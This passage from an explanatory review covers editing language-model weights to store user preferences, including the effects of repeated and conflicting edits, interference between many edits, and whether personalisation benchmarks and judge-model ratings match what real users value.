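A developer who edits a preference may have to edit it again. Gu and colleagues simulated this in three rounds of 1,000 edits each. The first round inserted the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third restored the correct answers. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model, given no passage, chose the most recently inserted answer.

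| Method | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 8.4 | 27.8 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 8.0 | 34.2 |

AlphaEdit never regained its first-round score, even though the third round inserted the same answers as the first. Gu and colleagues attribute this to lasting traces of the conflicting edits. They may be right, but the total number of edits could also explain it. The model had received 3,000 edits by then, and Jung and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's performance fell sharply after around 3,000 edits in a similar model, even without deliberate reversals. Replacing the second round with 1,000 edits to unrelated facts could separate the two explanations. The low second-round scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how often an unedited model would choose the false answers.

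For one user, the equivalent would be three edits: cycling, then swimming after a knee injury, then cycling again once the knee has healed. After each edit, the test should include "What's my hobby?", a choice between a bike tour and a day at the lake, and an implicit question such as "What should I do this weekend?" It would also have to allow for old answers that were once true, which are rare with facts. The old answer about an asteroid's discoverer was wrong, but the swimmer did use to cycle and may still enjoy hearing about the Tour de France, so an ideal edit would change the recommendation and keep the history of cycling.

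Prompting has an advantage here, because a developer can delete or rewrite a note. Zhao and colleagues also tested conversations with two conflicting preferences and scored whether models followed the later one. Models followed it more often than when it was the only preference in the conversation, perhaps because a second preference draws attention to preferences in general.

A developer could avoid leftovers from old edits by keeping the original weights and reapplying the current preferences to them whenever one changed. At the 0.2 seconds per edit that Huang and colleagues measured for FT-M, 20 preferences would take about four seconds. The developer would then have to keep a list of the user's preferences, the same list needed to put them in a prompt.

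### Many preferences in one model

Most people have more than one preference, and the evidence on storing many edits is discouraging for older methods. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then marked free replies as in their single-edit tests. They report that methods other than FT-M averaged 9.3% on the edited questions, but their table shows that this average includes FT-M, and without it the figure is about 2.8%. FT-M averaged 40.5% but also changed unrelated answers. On Llama-3-8b, it scored 22.9% on the edited questions and only 0.4% on a test of whether unrelated answers stayed the same.

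When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make only 100 edits, in five batches of 20, the first batch's score fell sharply as later batches were added. MEMIT worked best with all the edits in one batch, and FT-M with one edit at a time, although neither reached 30% after 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8b.

The ROME formula helps to explain why old edits fade. If edit $j$ has the key $k_j$ and the output $v_j$, a share $a_j(k_1)$ of each later change also reaches the first edit's subject. After $n$ edits, the layer's output for the first subject is

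$$\hat W_n k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} a_j(k_1)\,\big(v_j - \hat W_{j-1}k_j\big)$$

A result for 1,000 facts may be too pessimistic for a user with 20 preferences, as an example with invented numbers suggests. Suppose every later edit leaks 2% of its change into the first edit, and the changes are equally large and point in unrelated directions. The total disturbance then grows with the square root of the number of edits. With 20 edits it is about 9% of one full change, which the first edit would probably survive. With 1,000 it is about 63%, or 20 times a full change if the changes all point the same way.

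Preferences have a different weakness, because they often share a subject. If a user loves both cycling and chess, two separate edits would attach to "hobby". The two keys are identical, so the share is 1 and the formula gives $v_2$, which means chess has completely replaced cycling. Facts about different people or places rarely overwrite each other this way. A developer could use "cycling and chess" as one target, but would have to notice the overlap first.

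GLIME tries to prevent this kind of interference in two ways. It retrains the model on a few earlier edits each time it makes a new one, and it removes the part of each new update that would disturb old ones. If $G$ is the update that training would normally make, and the columns of $B$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that summarise earlier updates, GLIME uses

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - BB^\top)$$

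$\tilde G$ produces no change for any key that is a combination of the columns of $B$. $B$ has at most 256 columns, so it can't protect everything indefinitely. Even so, GLIME scored 83.0%, compared with 60.4% for AlphaEdit and 1.4% for MEMIT after the same edits. In a separate run, GLIME remained much more stable than AlphaEdit up to 5,000 edits.

Jung and colleagues didn't test FT-M, the strongest method on UPQA, and their edits concern mutually unrelated facts. The closest evidence for one person's views is the survey experiment by Huang, Chen and Yen, in which one model reproduced about 89% of 200 stored answers, though each answer had its own question. Huang and colleagues report no test in which one model holds several of the same user's preferences, so it is unknown whether FT-M would still score 95% on implicit questions if the model stored even one more hobby for that user.

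## Do these scores predict personalisation that real users value?

The users in Huang and colleagues' UPQA are invented, so they could not judge whether editing improved the model's replies. The survey experiment by Huang, Chen and Yen involved real people, but it tested whether a model could predict their answers, not whether they liked its replies. The improvement in prediction was also smaller than the exact-match rate suggests. On questions whose options form a scale, editing raised exact matches from 35.48% to 43.00%, but the average distance between the model's answer and the person's, with each answer option weighted equally, fell only from 1.073 to 1.067 steps.

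Before an edit can help a real user, a developer or a program has to find the preference in what the user says. The assistant then has to decide whether the preference matters for the current question and write a reply the user likes better than a generic one. UPQA supplies the preference, asks only questions where it should matter, and checks the reply for a target answer. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied finding the preference, judging its relevance and writing the reply as separate tasks, using 550 conversations from 50 real users and almost 19,000 human judgements.

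### Finding the preference

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Llama 3.3 70B listed "attributes" of each user, meaning lasting facts and preferences, and three people checked whether the conversations supported them. They also checked attributes from invented conversations, including some from PrefEval. An additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations were doubtful or wrong, compared with those from invented ones.

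More than half of the questioned attributes were overgeneralisations. For example, the model inferred from a single translation request that the user was learning French. Others came from treating details of a task as facts about the user, such as inferring from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

If a developer turned the first mistake into an edit, the model could answer "French" to "What language am I learning?" and get full marks, because a test like UPQA marks answers against the stored preference, even if that preference is wrong. Developers can fix many of these mistakes before editing, though. In a trial with 250 attributes, Zhang and colleagues used a small classifier to flag doubtful ones and sent those back to the model for revision. The share of attributes that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

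Users often reveal a preference while asking for something else, such as help with an email that mentions what they like to eat. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of PersonaMem-v3, simulated this with 1,000 invented users and conversation histories of up to 128,000 tokens. Six OpenAI models from 2025 reached 37% to 48% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The table shows average accuracy by kind of preference.

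| Kind of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype about the user's background | 48.9% ± 5.7 |
| Neutral | 41.6% ± 3.3 |
| Goes against a stereotype | 33.0% ± 5.0 |
| Stays the same | 40.1% ± 2.7 |
| Changes over time | 35.4% ± 10.5 |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% ± 4.9 |
| Belongs to someone else, and the model has to recognise this | 17.5% ± 11.7 |

The last row is the most worrying for editing. If a user asks for a translation of their sister's message about climbing, a system could wrongly store climbing as the user's own hobby. An edit could then apply that preference perfectly and still make the assistant worse. The average of 17.5% is below the guessing rate, perhaps because the models tended to choose the option that suited the other person, but the results varied too widely to be sure.

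Removing irrelevant conversations to shorten the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens made no significant difference, so length was not the main difficulty. Training helped more. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained to summarise each history in about 2,000 tokens, reached 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Users can read and correct a summary like this, so it might be a good place to check a preference before writing it into a model's weights.

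For RealPref, Guo and colleagues expressed the same preferences in four ways:

- a direct statement
- a mention during a conversation about something else
- a hint, such as a metaphor or a rhetorical question
- experiences that the user reports over several sessions

In histories of about 37,000 tokens, scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell clearly as the preference became less direct. Other models' scores changed less, possibly because they rarely used the preference when writing freely.

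The benchmark also has 300 preferences that users never express but that follow from others. Someone who buys eco-friendly cosmetics, for example, may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Models did worse on these. Even with a reminder to consider past preferences, the two GPT-5 models scored lower on them than they had on the original preferences without a reminder.

In both benchmarks, the models read the preference from the conversation, so the scores apply to edited models only by analogy. They are more relevant to the step before an edit, when a system must work out what to store. Both benchmarks also use invented users, and Guo and colleagues describe RealPref as a controlled diagnostic test, not a full simulation of how real people behave.

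### Deciding whether it matters

Zhang and colleagues next had three people and five models label pairs of a request and one user attribute by whether the attribute should change the reply at all. Each person labelled about 20% of the 3,969 pairs "yes", and the models labelled between 40% and 60% "yes". The human figure would probably be even lower in everyday use, because the researchers had first removed combinations of user and request for which Llama classified fewer than two attributes as relevant.

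They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Agreement (kappa) averaged 0.43 between two people, 0.60 between two models, and 0.30 between a person and a model. A panel of judge models could therefore agree on which preferences are relevant and still disagree with people.

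Part of the disagreement comes from how often models mark attributes as relevant. If a person marks 20% of the attributes and a model marks those plus another 30%, they agree on 70% of the pairs. Chance alone would give 50%, so kappa is only 0.4, even though the model missed none of the person's choices. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that models can often distinguish wanted from unwanted preferences but apply them too readily.

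Training on the human labels made a small model more selective. People agreed with 61% of the attributes it selected, up from 27%, but it found only 67% of the relevant ones, down from 94%. The improvement may justify missing a user's hobby more often, but not a peanut allergy.

### Writing a reply that people prefer

For the last task, five models answered each request with and without the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. The same three annotators compared the replies on a scale from 1, a strong preference for the generic reply, to 5, a strong preference for the personalised one. Their average rating was 3.18, slightly favouring personalisation, but they rated the personalised reply no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The same five models also judged the replies and gave higher average ratings, between 3.41 and 4.02.

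Zhang and colleagues conclude that judge models are unreliable substitutes for people. This is clearly true of the size of the benefit, but the best judges rank replies better than their low correlations suggest. The highest correlation with the average human rating was 0.38, while the annotators' ratings correlated at only about 0.33 with each other. If a fourth person agreed equally well with each of the three, that person's expected correlation with their average would be roughly

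$$\frac{3 \times 0.325}{\sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.325}} \approx 0.44$$

The best judge is only a little below this, but the worst is far below it, at 0.11. A judge model can therefore be useful for choosing between two replies and still exaggerate how much personalisation helps.

People rated replies that mentioned the user's attributes almost the same as replies that didn't, with a difference of 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges rated replies with these mentions higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. If people don't care whether a reply mentions their preference, a higher acknowledgement rate may not mean better replies.

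But the annotators were judging on behalf of strangers. A cyclist might welcome a suggested route that an annotator finds presumptuous. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked users directly. Their tool, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, proposes ways to tailor the answer to a question, and writes a report. It had done well in tests with invented users and judge models. The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each as they tried the tool with their own questions and papers they had chosen.

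The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. Their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. Some profiles described all of a researcher's work in terms that were true of only a few papers. Some proposals narrowed the question too much.

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether judge models could predict these complaints. They gave four models the information the user had seen and six worked examples. The test included two outputs the user liked for every one the user disliked, so answering "satisfied" every time would be right 67% of the time. None of the models did significantly better than this.

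Without a comparison, the 73% doesn't show how much personalisation helped. In an earlier trial, all five participants preferred the personalised report to a generic one, but they liked personalised and generic proposals about equally. The team also looked at 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a large conference on language processing, and found that only two had run studies with real end users.

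### Who benefits, and who judges?

An average can hide large differences between users. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese assistant, all from sessions in which users had given negative feedback. It describes each user by seven features, such as age group, region, education and how often the user rates replies. Seven assistants answered every request with and without this profile, and an evaluator model trained on real users' behaviour compared the two replies.

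When the evaluator couldn't see the user's profile, it preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When it could see the profile, this fell to 54.8%, still a majority. Giving it a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of that drop, which puts the figure at about 59%, so more than half of the drop depended on having the right user's profile.

The result also depended on the user. With the right profile, the evaluator preferred personalised replies in 62.8% of comparisons for users who often gave both kinds of feedback, 61.3% for those who were mostly critical, and 39.5% for those who never gave feedback. Users who gave little or no feedback lowered the overall average because they made up about two thirds of the cases. Profiles were also more useful at the start of a conversation, where the evaluator preferred the personalised reply 50.2% of the time, compared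 with 41.2% when there was earlier dialogue.

These scores are a model's judgements. Hong and colleagues tested the evaluator on 800 pairs of replies for which logs showed the real user's preference. With the profile, its choice matched the user's 81.9% of the time, close to the 82.7% average of ten human annotators. It could still be biased on the main comparison, where the assistants that shortened their replies most when they had a profile also did worst. The evaluator may partly have favoured longer replies. The profiles are also quite different from a stated preference. An assistant that knows a user's age and region still doesn't know that they love cycling, so this is weak evidence about whether storing a hobby would help.

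### The case for short-answer tests

User studies can't replace a test like UPQA, because they take too long for a developer to repeat after every change to an editing method. The interviews about MyScholarQA took more than 31 hours of participants' time. Huang and colleagues chose short answers for UPQA because they are efficient to mark and easy to standardise, and their run over 200 entries with FT-M took about 38 minutes, including less than a minute of editing.

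Short answers also make failures easier to explain. The right answer to "What's my hobby?" doesn't depend on the user's mood, but someone may dislike an edited model's weekend plan only because they want a rest. ROME's failure on paraphrased questions was obvious from 100 entries, so there would be little point in recruiting volunteers to confirm it.

Many user studies are also too small to compare similar methods. Hong and colleagues cite a review of 548 user-experience studies with a median of 20 participants. If 20 people each choose once between two methods, at least 15 must choose the same one for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 60% of all users preferred one method, a study of this size would detect that preference only about one time in eight.

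These advantages are greatest for literal and paraphrased questions, because only the user can judge whether a reply to an implicit question was welcome. Balepur and colleagues consider tests without real users necessary but insufficient, which seems right for preference edits too. The table shows which claims each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't establish |
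|---|---|---|
| UPQA's literal and paraphrased questions | The model recalls the stored preference | The preference is true of a real user |
| UPQA's implicit questions | The edit changes replies to indirect questions | The user likes the new replies |
| Survey answers (Huang, Chen and Yen) | An edited model predicts real people's answers better | Those people prefer its replies |
| PersonaMem-v2 and RealPref | Models often miss preferences that users reveal indirectly | An edited model fails to use a preference it has stored |
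| Ratings by annotators (Zhang and colleagues) | Judge models overstate the benefit of personalisation | The users themselves would give the same ratings |
| Interviews with users (Balepur and colleagues) | Real users notice faults that other tests miss | Preference edits cause the same faults |
| UXBench Pro | The estimated benefit depends on the user and the evaluator | A particular preference edit is worth making |

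A study could directly test the link between UPQA scores and users' opinions. Volunteers would state their preferences, and researchers would use several methods to edit a model for each volunteer, with a separate copy for each method. The volunteers would then ask their own questions and compare replies from the edited models, the unedited model and a model with the preference in its prompt, without knowing which was which. If the methods with higher UPQA scores also produced the replies that volunteers preferred, researchers would have good reason to use the scores when choosing between methods. Including the prompted model would show whether editing gives users any benefit over a short note in the prompt.
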